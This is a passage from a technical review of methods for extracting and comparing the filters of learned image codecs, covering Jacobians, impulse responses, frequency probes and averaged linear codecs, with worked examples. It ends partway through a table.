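To test these predictions, we first need to extract filters from a trained codec. Each number in the code depends on several layers with nonlinear steps between them, so the first layer's weights are not the filters we want. Researchers have tried three ways to get them: differentiating the network at a particular image, decoding an artificial code, and passing an artificial image through the whole codec.

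### Jacobians

The first method is exact for some networks that use ReLU as their nonlinear step. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so for any given image it multiplies each number in a layer by either one or zero. Mohan, Kadkhodaie and colleagues (2019), in *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks*, used this fact to interpret denoisers, which are networks that remove noise from photographs. If such a network has no biases (additive constants), its output for an image $x$ is

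$$f(x) = W_L M_{L-1} W_{L-1} \cdots M_1 W_1\, x = J(x)\,x.$$

Here the $W$ matrices hold the layers' weights, and each $M$ is a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros that marks which numbers ReLU kept. Their product is a single matrix. Unless an input to ReLU is exactly zero, a small enough change to the image doesn't change any $M$, so this matrix is also the network's Jacobian at $x$. Each row is the exact filter, with one weight per pixel, that computes one output from this image.

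A network with two inputs and one output is small enough to work through by hand:

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For the input $(3,1)$, the first layer gives $3-1=2$ and $3+1=4$. Both are positive, so ReLU changes nothing and the filter is $W_2W_1 = (3,1)$. The output is $3\cdot 3 + 1\cdot 1 = 10$. For the input $(1,3)$, the first layer gives $-2$ and $4$. ReLU replaces the $-2$ with zero, which removes the first row of $W_1$ from the calculation. The filter is now $2\cdot(1,1) = (2,2)$, and the output is $2\cdot 1 + 2\cdot 3 = 8$.

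So the same weights apply a lopsided filter to one input and an even one to the other. The network switches filters where the two input values are equal. Both filters give the same output there, so the output never jumps. If input values can be negative, the network has two more filters, $(1,-1)$ and $(0,0)$. A real encoder has thousands of ReLU units, so it has a vast number of possible filters. Only measurements on photographs can show how much the filters vary in practice.

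Doubling the input to $(6,2)$ doubles the output to 20 and leaves the filter unchanged. Mohan and colleagues proved that every bias-free ReLU network scales this way, with $f(\alpha x) = \alpha f(x)$ for any $\alpha \geq 0$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $\alpha$ at $\alpha = 1$ gives $f(x) = J(x)x$ again, so we can read the Jacobian as a set of filters in any differentiable network with this scaling property.

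A quick check is to multiply an image by a constant and see whether the output scales by the same factor. Markou (2026), in *Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser*, ran this check on a trained denoiser and found a relative error below 0.0001. A single layer that divides by a statistic of its current input would raise the error to about 0.9. Markou therefore recommends checking every trained network instead of relying on its design.

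### Biases and normalisation

Codecs in practical use have biases, and many have GDN layers. With biases, a ReLU network computes $f(x) = J(x)x + c(x)$, where $c(x)$ is the remainder that the filters don't account for. Suppose the example network subtracts 1 from its first hidden number before applying ReLU. For $(3,1)$, the hidden numbers become 1 and 4, and the output is 9. The filter is still $(3,1)$, which gives 10, so the remainder is $-1$. For $(1,3)$, ReLU still removes the first hidden number, so the remainder is zero. The remainder therefore depends on the image, as the filter does.

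*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) proves that adding a gradient term for every bias recovers the output of such a network exactly. *Hidden Activations Are Not Enough I* (Armenta, 2026) collects all of these terms in one extra column beside the filters. This completes the description, but the extra column does not show which pixels matter. In the denoisers that Mohan and colleagues studied, the remainder was small at the noise levels used in training and grew very rapidly beyond them. The filters of an ordinary codec with biases might therefore account for most of its output on ordinary photographs, but someone would have to measure this for each codec.

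GDN causes a larger discrepancy. Ballé (2018), in *Efficient Nonlinear Transforms for Lossy Image Compression*, gives the formula as

$$y_i = \frac{z_i}{d_i}, \qquad d_i^2 = \beta_i + \gamma_{i1} z_1^2 + \gamma_{i2} z_2^2 + \cdots,$$

where $d_i$ is a positive divisor, the $z_j$ are the filter responses at one spot, and training sets $\beta_i$ and the $\gamma_{ij}$. Take a single response $z = 2$ with $\beta = \gamma = 1$. The output is $2/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.89$. The slope at that point is only 0.089, because a larger $z$ also increases the divisor, and slope times input gives 0.18. The Jacobian accounts for a fifth of the output. In general, for one GDN layer it accounts for the fraction $\beta_i/d_i^2$, so it does worst where responses are strong, as they are at clear edges. The approximate inverse of GDN in the decoder multiplies where GDN divides, and there the Jacobian overstates the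 output, by up to a factor of two.

Language models pose the same problem, since their normalisation layers also divide by a measure of overall strength. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) computed the divisor for a given input, held it fixed, and then differentiated. The resulting "detached" Jacobian reproduced the models' output for that input with a relative error of about one in a million, while the ordinary Jacobian did not. The same step works for GDN. In the example, it gives a weight of $1/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.447$, and multiplying this by the input of 2 gives the full output of 0.89. Biases elsewhere in the codec would still leave a remainder.

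Multiplying the input by the detached weight, 0.447, gives the output, whereas the ordinary slope, 0.089, measures how the output would respond to a small change in the input. The two are equal in a bias-free ReLU network but can differ severalfold in a codec with GDN, so a comparison of two such codecs has to use the same kind of derivative for both. Detaching also requires choosing which quantity to hold fixed. Some layers in Golden's models multiply two quantities that both depend on the input, and holding the other one fixed would have given a different matrix with the same output. In GDN the divisor is the obvious choice, but the choice is less obvious in the many newer codecs with layers that multiply in this way.

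Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues avoided these difficulties by training a modified codec. They removed every bias from the factorized-prior design and replaced GDN with ReLU, which made compression slightly worse. In Ballé's measurements, GDN beat ReLU and other alternatives by about 0.6 to 0.7 dB at the highest bit rate, but the differences largely disappeared at low rates, which suggests that the substitution matters most at high rates. It also changes how the codec treats contrast. In the bias-free version, doubling every pixel value doubles every number in the code before rounding, which GDN is partly meant to prevent. The exact filters are therefore good evidence about the modified codec but weaker evidence about the standard design.

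### Separate Jacobians for encoder and decoder

A codec rounds its code between the encoder and the decoder. The derivative of rounding is zero almost everywhere, so the Jacobian of the whole codec is also zero and contains no filters. Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues therefore write one equation for each half:

$$y = J_{\text{enc}}(x)\,x, \qquad \hat{x} = J_{\text{dec}}(y)\,y.$$

The rows of $J_{\text{enc}}$ are encoder filters, and the columns of $J_{\text{dec}}$ are decoder basis functions. Evaluating $J_{\text{dec}}$ at the rounded code describes the decoder as it is actually used. The columns, weighted by the code values, must then add up to the restored image. This constrains only their weighted sum, so the decoder's slopes are still not fully determined.

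The modified codec turns a 128×128-pixel colour patch into 192 channels of 8×8 numbers, so its encoder Jacobian has 12,288 rows of 49,152 weights, or about 600 million weights. Each patch has its own Jacobian. To compare filters across images, Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues used 16×16-pixel patches, so that each channel produces one number and the Jacobian has only 192 rows of 768 weights.

Jacobians have an advantage over internal activations for comparing separately trained networks. Armenta points out that reordering or rescaling a network's hidden units changes its activations even when the function stays the same. These changes don't affect the Jacobian and the remainder, which depend only on the function near the image. Armenta could therefore compare three image classifiers of different designs without matching up their units, because all three had the same inputs and the same list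 of output classes. Two encoders share only their inputs. Their latent channels have no common order, so a researcher still has to match the rows of one Jacobian to the rows of the other.

Avoiding that decision requires testing a weaker claim. Mohan and colleagues analysed their denoisers through the singular value decomposition $J = USV^{\top}$, which expresses a matrix as a set of input patterns (the columns of $V$), strengths ($S$) and output patterns (the columns of $U$). If one encoder's code is a rotated copy of another's, its Jacobian is $QJ$ for some rotation $Q$. The rows of the two Jacobians can look entirely different, but their strengths and input patterns are the same. Comparing only these therefore cannot distinguish a codec that stores the sum and difference of two pixels from one that stores the raw pixels.

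### Impulse responses

Duan and colleagues' method of decoding one number at a time requires no derivatives, and it works on codecs with biases and GDN. Let $\delta_i$ be a code with the value $k_i$ at the centre of channel $i$ and zeros everywhere else. The basis function of that channel is

$$b_i = g_s(\delta_i),$$

where $g_s$ is the decoder. Engineers call such an output an impulse response. In a linear codec, decoding multiplies the code by a matrix, so $b_i$ is simply one column of that matrix times $k_i$.

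In a linear codec, $k_i$ only scales the pattern, but in a nonlinear codec its size and sign can change the pattern itself. Suppose the earlier two-layer example, without the bias, is a decoder that turns two code numbers into one pixel. The code $(1,0)$ gives a pixel value of 3, but $(-1,0)$ gives 0, where a linear decoder would give $-3$. Duan and colleagues set $k_i$ to the largest value that the channel reached on the Kodak images, a standard set of 24 test photographs. *Color Learning for Image Compression* (Prativadibhayankaram, Richter and colleagues, 2023) instead encoded a single photograph and used each channel's largest value in its code. These two rules could produce somewhat different basis functions for the same codec, so a comparison between codecs needs to use the same rule for each.

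Another variant keeps all of one channel's values from a real photograph and sets the other channels to zero. *A Study on the Effect of Color Spaces in Learned Image Compression* used it in 2024 alongside impulse responses and obtained a low-resolution version of the photograph from the top channel alone.

Reading a decoder this way assumes that its separate outputs add up. Duan and colleagues tested this assumption, which they call separability. They took the code $z$ of a real image, decoded each channel on its own, added the results, and compared the sum with the normally decoded image:

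$$\text{MSE}_{\text{channel}} = \text{MSE}\Big(g_s'(z),\; \sum_i g_s'(\tilde{z}_i)\Big), \qquad g_s'(z) = g_s(z) - g_s(0).$$

Here $\tilde{z}_i$ is the code with every channel except $i$ set to zero. The subtraction is necessary because a decoder with biases produces some picture even from an empty code, and adding up 128 separately decoded channels would count that picture 128 times. A second version of the test decodes each position separately, with all its channels, and adds up the results.

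A linear decoder has an error of exactly zero. The two-layer example has a nonzero error because the code $(3,1)$ decodes to 10, while $(3,0)$ and $(0,1)$ decode to 9 and 2, which add up to 11. For five learned codecs, Duan and colleagues found errors below 0.005 on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, and took this as support for separability. But an error of 0.005 corresponds to a PSNR of only 23 dB, and they noticed blurring in the summed images, so the decoders are roughly additive at best. The two versions of the test also decode groups of numbers, either all the positions in a channel or all the channels at a position, so a good score does not directly validate a basis function made from one number.

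Another problem is that natural images don't produce codes with a single nonzero number. The decoder learned from codes in which many channels and positions were active at once, so training didn't determine how it should respond to a lone impulse. In a bias-free ReLU decoder, the impulse response is $k_i$ times column $i$ of its Jacobian at $\delta_i$. In a photograph's code, number $i$ is instead multiplied by column $i$ of the Jacobian at that code. The two columns can differ because ReLU may set different values to zero in each case. In the example, the second code number adds 2 to the pixel when it is alone, but only 1 as part of the code $(3,1)$.

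Impulse responses also describe only the decoder. Duan and colleagues assumed that their conclusions extend to the encoder because the two networks are roughly inverses of each other. But even perfect inverses can have different patterns. For example, a linear decoder with the basis functions $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ turns the code $(c_1, c_2)$ into the pixels $a = c_1 + c_2$ and $b = c_2$. Its encoder must compute $c_1 = a - b$ and $c_2 = b$. The first basis function affects only one pixel, while the corresponding filter subtracts one pixel from the other. The patterns are the same, apart from scaling, only if the basis functions are perpendicular. In theory, perpendicular axes are preferable at high quality, but this may not hold at realistic bit rates.

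### Frequency probes

Engineers often test audio equipment by playing one pure tone at a time and recording the output. In *Benchmarking Neural Image Compression with DCT-Based Spectral Diagnostics*, Kalmykov, Dibo and colleagues (2026) test image codecs the same way. They make each test image by adding a single DCT wave to a mid-grey background, using the same scale for every frequency. The wave appears as stripes or, if it varies in both directions, as a checkerboard-like pattern. They then compress and restore the image, subtract the grey, and compute the DCT of the result.

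If the original wave has a coefficient of 1 at its own frequency, the restored image has some coefficient $g$ there, which is the gain. Let $E$ be the sum of the squared coefficients at all other frequencies. Leakage is the share of the output's energy at those other frequencies:

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{E}{g^2 + E}, \qquad \text{squared error} = (1-g)^2 + E.$$

Neither gain nor leakage determines the other, as some simple cases show.

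| Restored image | Gain | $E$ | Leakage | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original wave | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The wave at a tenth of its strength | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |
| The full wave plus a false pattern | 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| A tenth of the wave plus a very faint false pattern | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.82 |

The second codec would look perfect if we measured only leakage, although it has almost erased the wave. The fourth would look far worse than the third, even though it adds much less false energy, because so little of the wave is left to compare that energy with. If we measured only gain, the third codec would look perfect despite its false pattern.

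Kalmykov and colleagues also tested many waves at once by placing them side by side as columns in one image. This is faster, but the codec processes neighbouring columns together, so only testing waves one at a time measures each frequency independently. For the eight learned codecs they tested, the two methods ranked the frequencies similarly, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.97 on the checkerboard-like waves. All the waves were grey, so the measurements don't show how a codec separates brightness from colour.

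Probe results depend on contrast. One released codec produced extreme outputs for 141 of 256 striped waves at full contrast, but for only 36 at half contrast. Probe results also transfer poorly to photographs. When the researchers used the gains from the combined image to predict the errors on six photographs, the predictions were 1.7 to 10 times too large for three learned codecs and more than ten times too small for JPEG. Predictions from a fuller linear model that included leakage were 8 to 44 times too large. Kalmykov and colleagues attribute these poor predictions to rate and rounding, which depend on everything else in the image. The failure for JPEG supports that explanation, since its transform is linear.

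Leakage can also differ greatly between codecs that treat photographs almost identically. Kalmykov and colleagues reduced leakage by at least 90% in all eight learned codecs by retraining only the decoders, while the PSNR on photographs fell by no more than 0.59 dB. A difference in leakage between two training runs might therefore come from parts of the decoder that photographs barely constrain.

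### Which method can test which claim?

| | Jacobian | Impulse response | Frequency probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the codec | Encoder and decoder, each separately | Decoder | Whole codec, including rounding |
| Input | Natural image, or its code | Artificial code | Artificial image |
| Scope | Local: exact at one image | One pattern per channel for all images, measured at one strength | One response per frequency, measured at one contrast and bit rate |
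| Changes to a standard codec | Remove biases and GDN for an exact reading without a remainder | None | None |
| What two codecs can be shown to share | Filters or basis functions | Basis functions | Input-output behaviour |

One codec might store the raw values of two pixels, and another their sum and difference. With fine enough rounding, both would restore every wave with a gain near 1 and almost no leakage, so frequency probes could not distinguish them, although their encoder Jacobians would differ at every image. Probes are better than Jacobians at detecting the effects of rounding, such as when the encoder's filters pick up a faint wave but their response rounds to zero in the code.

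Impulse responses are the easiest to compare across many published codecs, since they require only the decoder and produce one picture per channel. But those pictures show how the decoder handles photographs only to the extent that the decoder is additive. A Jacobian describes how the codec handles a single photograph, so a general claim about the codec's filters requires computing Jacobians for many photographs and checking that they agree.

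## Does one trained codec apply the same filters to every image?

A ReLU encoder could use a different set of filters for every photograph. Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues (July 2026, revised October) found that the filters in a trained codec that matter most for the restored image change least from image to image. They also averaged the filters over many images to build a fixed linear codec, which nearly matched the network at low bit rates but fell behind at higher ones.

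Some of this consistency would appear even in an untrained network, because all of a channel's filters come from the same weights.

### Important channels and consistent channels

The bias-free codec has 192 latent channels and is based on the four-layer factorized-prior design that Ballé and colleagues published in 2018. Each encoder layer applies 5×5 filters and halves the height and width of its input, so each latent channel has one number per 16×16 block of pixels. Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues trained the codec on Vimeo-90k, a large set of video frames, following the protocol of *CompressAI*, an open library of learned codecs (Bégaint, Feltman and colleagues, 2020). Most of the analysis uses three networks, with lambda set to 0.05, 0.8 and 2.0.

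JPEG's patterns have a natural order, from coarse to fine, but the channels of a learned codec do not. The researchers therefore ranked them with an importance score:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{P}} \lVert a_i(x)\rVert \cdot |y_i(x)|.$$

Here $\mathcal{P}$ is a set of image patches, $a_i(x)$ is the encoder filter of channel $i$ at patch $x$, and $y_i(x)$ is the filter's output. In the earlier two-input network, the filter $(3,1)$ has length 3.16 and outputs 10, and the filter $(2,2)$ has length 2.83 and outputs 8. The score over those two inputs is therefore $(31.6 + 22.6)/2 = 27.1$.

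To check the ranking, the researchers reconstructed images from the top channel alone, then from the top two, and so on. PSNR levelled off after 17 channels at lambda 0.05, 77 at lambda 0.8 and 115 at lambda 2.0. These networks had 192 latent channels, while Ballé and colleagues had used 320 for their three highest values of lambda. Since at most 115 channels noticeably improved PSNR, having only 192 probably didn't constrain the networks.

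The researchers also measured how consistent each channel's filter is across images. They took a 16×16 patch from the centre of each of 434 training images and computed every channel's filter at each patch. They then took the magnitude of each filter's Fourier transform and, for each channel, correlated these spectra across all 93,961 pairs of patches. A channel's consistency is the average of its correlations.

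Comparing strengths alone ignores a pattern's position and sign. The filters $(1,-1,0,0)$, $(0,0,1,-1)$ and $(-1,1,0,0)$ all have the same spectrum, so this measure treats them as identical. The researchers chose it because they wanted to compare frequency content, not alignment. But the first and third filters give outputs of opposite sign, and their average is zero. A channel could therefore be perfectly consistent by this measure and still have no usable average filter.

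Two statistics measure how well the importance ranking agrees with the consistency ranking. Kendall's tau takes the number of channel pairs that both rankings put in the same order, subtracts the number they order differently, and divides by the total number of pairs. For example, if one ranking is A, B, C and the other is A, C, B, tau is $(2-1)/3 = 0.33$. Tau averages zero for unrelated rankings. In all three networks, tau was highest among the top channels and declined as more were included, so the most important filters tend to be the most consistent.

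The other statistic, normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), gives more weight to agreement near the top of the rankings. It rose with the number of channels considered and levelled off near 17, 77 and 115 channels. Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues took this rise as confirmation that the rankings agree, but it is weak evidence because the score also rises for unrelated rankings. If the credit for a channel falls linearly with its rank, two unrelated rankings of 192 channels score about 0.50 when only the first place counts and about 0.86 when all places count, while identical rankings score 1 throughout. The early, steep part of the curve is more informative, because the score for unrelated rankings hardly changes over the first 17 places.

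### The similarity that comes from shared weights

For a given patch, ReLU only determines which hidden units take part in the calculation, so two patches that activate many of the same units get similar filters, whatever the weights are.

Suppose the network has one wide hidden layer, where unit $j$ has random input weights $v_j$ and a random output weight $w_j$. The filter at input $x$ is

$$a(x) = \sum_{j\,:\,v_j \cdot x > 0} w_j v_j.$$

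A unit takes part if $v_j$ points within 90 degrees of $x$, which is true of half of all directions. If a second input $x'$ lies at an angle $t$ from $x$, measured in radians, then a share $(\pi - t)/2\pi$ of all directions lie within 90 degrees of both. The dot product of $a(x)$ and $a(x')$ has a term for every pair of units, but terms from two different units have random signs and nearly cancel. What remains is proportional to the number of units active for both inputs. Dividing by the number active for one input gives the cosine similarity:

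$$\cos\big(a(x), a(x')\big) \approx \frac{(\pi - t)/2\pi}{1/2} = 1 - \frac{t}{\pi}.$$

*Analysis and Extension of Arc-Cosine Kernels for Large Margin Classification* (2011) gives the same expression as a measure of similarity between inputs to a large random network of threshold units.

In the two-input example, $(3,1)$ and $(1,3)$ are 53 degrees apart. A wide random network would give filters with a similarity of about 0.70 for these inputs, compared with 0.89 for the example's two filters.

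Photographs are usually closer together than that. Bégaint and colleagues specify pixel values between 0 and 1 with no further normalisation. Since no value is negative, two patches can never be more than 90 degrees apart, so the formula never gives less than 0.5. Suppose two grey patches each have an average brightness of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and their details are unrelated. Then $\cos t = 0.25/0.26$, the angle is about 16 degrees, and the expected similarity of the filters is 0.91 without any learning.

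The encoder has three ReLU steps, which lowers the figure. *Invariance of Weight Distributions in Rectified MLPs* (2017) gives the rule for how a wide random ReLU layer changes the angle between two inputs:

$$\cos t_{\text{next}} = \frac{\sin t + (\pi - t)\cos t}{\pi}.$$

The similarity of the filters is then the product of $1 - t/\pi$ over the three layers, using each layer's own angle.

| Angle between the patches | Filter similarity, one ReLU layer | Filter similarity, three ReLU layers |
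|---|---|---|
| 16° | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| 30° | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| 60° | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| 90° | 0.50 | 0.20 |

In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) proved that the correlation between a random network's gradients at two inputs halves with every layer, which would give a lower figure of 0.125 after three layers. Their proof assumes that a quarter of the units in each layer are active for both inputs, as if a coin flip decided whether each unit was active for each input. But they found that this share grows with depth in networks without batch normalization, a step that rescales each layer's values. The table includes that effect.

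These are cosine similarities, while Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues correlated the strengths of frequencies. For filters that resemble white noise, the correlation is roughly the square of the cosine similarity, so 0.76 becomes about 0.58. A correlation of that size between two typical patches would therefore not be evidence that training had made the filters consistent. The baseline for this codec could be higher or lower, because a convolutional encoder reuses the same small filters at every position. Computing the same correlations on the codec before training would measure the baseline, but the study does not include this test. Training can also change the baseline. Balduzzi and colleagues analysed only untrained networks and expected gradients to become more alike during training.

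The link between importance and consistency is harder to explain this way. In an untrained network, all the channels are statistically alike, so shared weights alone don't explain why some channels are more consistent than others, or why those are the important ones.

Still, the link may have uninteresting causes. At lambda 0.05, 175 of the 192 channels contribute almost nothing to the restored image. Training barely constrains their filters, so they may vary at random, as the researchers suggest. In any comparison that includes them, used channels will be more consistent than unused ones. This can't explain the high tau values among the top channels, but brightness might. Because pixel values are never negative, a filter that responds to average brightness gives large outputs and so has a high importance score. Its spectrum also has a tall peak at frequency zero, and two spectra that share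 a tall peak correlate strongly even if they differ everywhere else.

Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues compare their finding with the DCT, which concentrates most of an image's energy in a few low-frequency coefficients. The comparison holds for the importance of the filters but not for their consistency across images, since all of the DCT's filters, including the unimportant ones, are the same for every image.

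### Patches smaller than the filters

The researchers wanted patches the size of the encoder's receptive field, which is the area of the image that can affect one number of the code. They used 16×16 pixels. But 16 pixels is the distance between neighbouring numbers of the code, and each number depends on a much larger area.

According to *Supervised Compression for Resource-Constrained Edge Computing Systems* (2021), the factorized-prior encoder has four layers, each with 5×5 filters that keep every second result. A number in the first layer depends on a strip 5 pixels wide. A number in the second layer combines five of these strips, each 2 pixels from the next, so it covers $5 + 4\cdot 2 = 13$ pixels. A number in the third layer covers $13 + 4\cdot 4 = 29$ pixels, and one in the fourth covers $29 + 4\cdot 8 = 61$. The operation count that Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues report matches this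 design. With 128 channels in the inner layers, the four encoder layers need 2,400, 25,600, 6,400 and 2,400 multiply-and-add operations per pixel, or 36,800 in total. The decoder needs the same number, which brings the total to the reported 73,600.

A 16×16 patch covers 7% of a 61×61 receptive field, and the network fills the rest with zeros. By the last layer, the patch has shrunk to 2×2 numbers, so at most 4 of the 25 weights in each 5×5 filter multiply values other than padding. Bégaint and colleagues recommend images of at least 64 pixels per side for the library's models.

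The correlations over 434 patches therefore describe cropped versions of the filters that the codec applies inside a photograph. They probably overstate consistency, because the cropped filters leave out surroundings that differ between images. The fixed codec described next mostly avoids this problem, because its filters come from 128×128-pixel images.

### Replacing the network with its average filters

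If a channel's filter hardly changes between images, one fixed filter should be able to replace it. For the two-input network, averaging the filters $(3,1)$ and $(2,2)$ gives $(2.5, 1.5)$. This fixed filter outputs 9 for the input $(3,1)$ and 7 for $(1,3)$, while the network outputs 10 and 8.

Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues did the same with the whole codec, averaging the encoder's Jacobians over a set of images and the decoder's Jacobians over those images' codes to get two fixed matrices. This test is stricter than the correlation of spectra, because filters that change sign or position between images would partly cancel in the average. It also uses filters taken from photographs, unlike the fixed frequency responses that poorly predicted codecs' errors on photographs.

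They tested the two matrices on the Kodak photographs, using the network with lambda 2.0. They compared them with the original network and with the DCT and KLT, both applied to separate blocks of 16×16 pixels. They fitted the KLT to the same images that supplied the Jacobians, once for each colour channel separately and once for all three together. All methods stored the same number of coefficients, which the researchers varied by adding channels or patterns one at a time, up to 115. They repeated the test with three rounding steps.

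The averaged filters beat the DCT and the KLT and reached PSNR values close to the network's, particularly at low bit rates. They kept more of their advantage over the two transforms when rounding was coarse. The trends were similar on CLIC, a set of photographs from a compression competition.

In a more realistic test, the researchers trained networks at six values of lambda between 0.05 and 0.8 and kept only the channels each one needed. They compared each network and its averaged filters with JPEG, using the network's own entropy model for both. The averaged filters beat JPEG in most settings, even without counting JPEG's header in the file size, but did not match the networks. The researchers call their averaging "naive" and think closing the gap requires more sophisticated or hybrid methods.

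So the leading filters are consistent enough for one fixed set to be useful. It is harder to say how consistent they are, because the results at low bit rates are the easiest to reproduce. With few channels in use, the code mainly holds coarse brightness and colour, which many reasonable averaging filters would capture. The gap at higher rates suggests that finer detail depends more on filters that adapt to the image.

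Part of that gap may arise because the average decoder doesn't necessarily undo the average encoder, rather than because the directions are inconsistent. Suppose that for one image the encoder doubles a single number and the decoder halves it, while for another image the encoder halves it and the decoder doubles it. The codec reconstructs both images perfectly, but the average encoder and the average decoder each multiply by 1.25, so together they make every image 56% too bright. Refitting the decoder to the averaged encoder would remove this kind of error and give a fairer measure of the loss from fixing the filters.

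### What the fixed filters cost

The researchers counted multiply-and-add operations per pixel for the encoder and decoder together:

| Method | 115 channels | 77 channels | 17 channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 73,600 | 73,600 | 73,600 |
| Averaged filters | 44,160 | 29,568 | 6,528 |
| KLT | 248 | 172 | 52 |
| DCT | 210 | 210 | 210 |

The averaged filters reduce the number of operations by 40% at 115 channels and 91% at 17. Each retained channel requires 384 operations per pixel, because the researchers treat every filter as spanning the whole 128×128 image. With three colours, that is 49,152 weights for each number in the code. A channel has 64 numbers, so the encoder needs $64 \times 49{,}152$ operations for 16,384 pixels, or 192 per pixel, and the decoder needs another 192.

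With all 192 channels, the averaged filters would need 73,728 operations per pixel, slightly more than the network itself, so all the savings come from dropping channels. The network is efficient because its layers share intermediate results, which is no longer possible when each filter is written out in full. A KLT pattern covers only one 16×16 block, so the KLT needs about 178 times fewer operations than the averaged filters at 115 channels, and about 126 times fewer at 17.

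The operation count for the averaged filters could be lower. Each number in the code depends on at most 61×61 pixels, so more than three quarters of the weights in each filter must be exactly zero. Skipping these would reduce the count to about 87 operations per pixel per channel, or roughly 10,000 per pixel for 115 channels and 1,500 for 17. The reductions would then be 86% and 98%, though the KLT would still need far fewer operations.

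### How a fixed linear codec can beat the KLT

The averaged-filter codec outperforms the KLT even though it is a linear transform and the KLT is, in theory, the best linear transform for Gaussian data when each coefficient has its own distribution. Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues suggest that this is because learned codecs find patterns suited to the trade-off between bits and error, whereas the DCT and KLT only concentrate energy and remove correlations.

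Correlation between colours can't fully explain why the learned filters beat the classical transforms. The researchers trained a codec on greyscale images, and both the network and its averaged filters still beat the DCT and KLT. They ran this test because the KLT fitted to all three colours together had done better than the other classical transforms when rounding was coarse, which suggested that the learned filters might mainly be exploiting that correlation.

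The learned filters also differ from the DCT, the KLT and JPEG in a way that the greyscale test does not remove. Those three cut the image into separate blocks, while the learned filters are up to 61 pixels wide and only 16 pixels apart, so they overlap heavily. Engineers have long known that overlap helps. *Lapped Transforms for Efficient Transform/Subband Coding* presents two overlapping transforms that concentrate energy better than a DCT of the same length. According to *Perceptually-Driven Video Coding with the Daala Video Codec* (2016), Daala's developers chose overlapping transforms partly because they remove the visible edges between blocks, although they add some ringing (faint ripples near edges).

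Overlap also matters in learned codecs. *Computationally-Efficient Neural Image Compression with Shallow Decoders* (2023) replaced a learned codec's decoder with a single linear layer modelled on JPEG. The layer's basis functions overlap because separate blocks could cause severe blocking artifacts in the restored images.

Overlap also helped at the bit rates where the averaged filters did best. In a student project at Stanford, Veiner (2000) compared an overlapping transform with the DCT on one test photograph. The overlapping transform was about 0.6 dB better at low bit rates, and the difference shrank above 1 bpp. At 0.09 bpp, the overlapping transform reached 24.7 dB, compared with 24.0 dB for the DCT.

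A standard model of photographs gives a rough limit on this effect. It assumes that neighbouring pixels have a correlation of 0.95, both horizontally and vertically, and that the correlation falls off geometrically with distance. In a row of $M$ pixels, the first contributes its full variance, and each later pixel adds only a fraction $1 - 0.95^2 = 0.0975$ of that. With fine rounding, the KLT's advantage over storing raw pixels is then $10.1 \times (M-1)/M$ dB for a row, and twice that for a square block. For 8×8 blocks this gives 17.69 dB. *Karhunen-Loève Transforms of Autoregressive Windows Based on Matched Symmetry Groups* reports the same figure, and 17.65 dB for the DCT, so in this model a codec that beats the DCT by more than 0.04 dB also beats the KLT. For 16×16 blocks the KLT reaches 18.96 dB, and with no block boundaries the limit is 20.22 dB.

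Overlap alone could therefore account for a lead of up to about 1.3 dB over a KLT on 16×16 blocks, as long as the model holds and the rounding steps are small. A larger lead would need another cause. Adding an overlapping transform to the comparison would show how much of the lead remains to be explained by learning.

Two other choices in the Kodak comparison may have put the classical transforms at a disadvantage. The first is the cap of 115 coefficients per block. A 16×16 colour block has 768 KLT coefficients, and a normal codec would store every one that didn't round to zero. The cap barely affected the network, which had learned to put nearly all the information into 115 channels. The cap matters most when rounding is fine, because fewer coefficients round to zero.

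The other choice is how the researchers counted bits. Their published formula builds one histogram from all of a method's coefficients, whereas the theory behind the KLT assumes a separate distribution for each coefficient. For two pixels with a correlation of 0.95, pooling the coefficients would cut the KLT's saving from 0.84 bit per coefficient to 0.34. Using the same formula for every method removes the advantage of the network's learned entropy model, but pooling need not hurt all the methods equally. The comparison with JPEG does not have this problem.

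### Networks with different lambdas

The study's only evidence about whether different networks share filters is a comparison of the networks trained with lambda 0.05 and lambda 2.0, which have different weights. Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues displayed the ten most important averaged filters of each network and saw strong similarities. In both, the leading filters emphasise horizontal structures, vertical structures and colour. Theory predicts such similarities for linear codecs.

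The researchers judged this likeness only by eye. Averaging may also exaggerate it, because details that vary between images cancel out and leave smoother, more generic patterns. A numerical comparison would have to pair the filters of the two networks and check whether the pairs match better than pairs from untrained networks.

Horizontal and vertical filters nearly tie with diagonal ones. If both networks really use horizontal and vertical filters, edges in the images may explain why. The square 5×5 grids from which both networks build their filters could also favour those two directions, whatever the images contain.

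The study does not compare different seeds or architectures. The researchers list its restriction to bias-free ReLU networks as a limitation and plan to extend the work to codecs with biases and other nonlinear steps.

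## Do codecs of different design learn the same basis functions?

Codecs of different design seem to share their coarsest patterns and, to a lesser extent, the separation of brightness from colour. They differ in how they treat fine detail. The evidence for sharing comes mostly from pictures that researchers compared by eye, while the evidence against it comes from measurements, though many of these were made on artificial images.

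### Patterns that look alike

Duan and colleagues decoded single channels of five codecs published between 2016 and 2021, and displayed the 24 channels with the highest bit rates. They started with a factorized-prior codec trained on greyscale photographs, whose basis functions reminded them of wavelets and Walsh-Hadamard patterns, simple patterns that engineers used long before neural networks. The colour codecs gave similar pictures, whatever their architecture, bit rate or training loss. Cheng2020, which has attention layers, looked most like Haar wavelets, while a 2021 codec by Chen and colleagues looked more like Walsh-Hadamard patterns.

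On a row of four pixels, these families differ as follows (before scaling):

| Family | Coarse patterns | Fine patterns |
|---|---|---|
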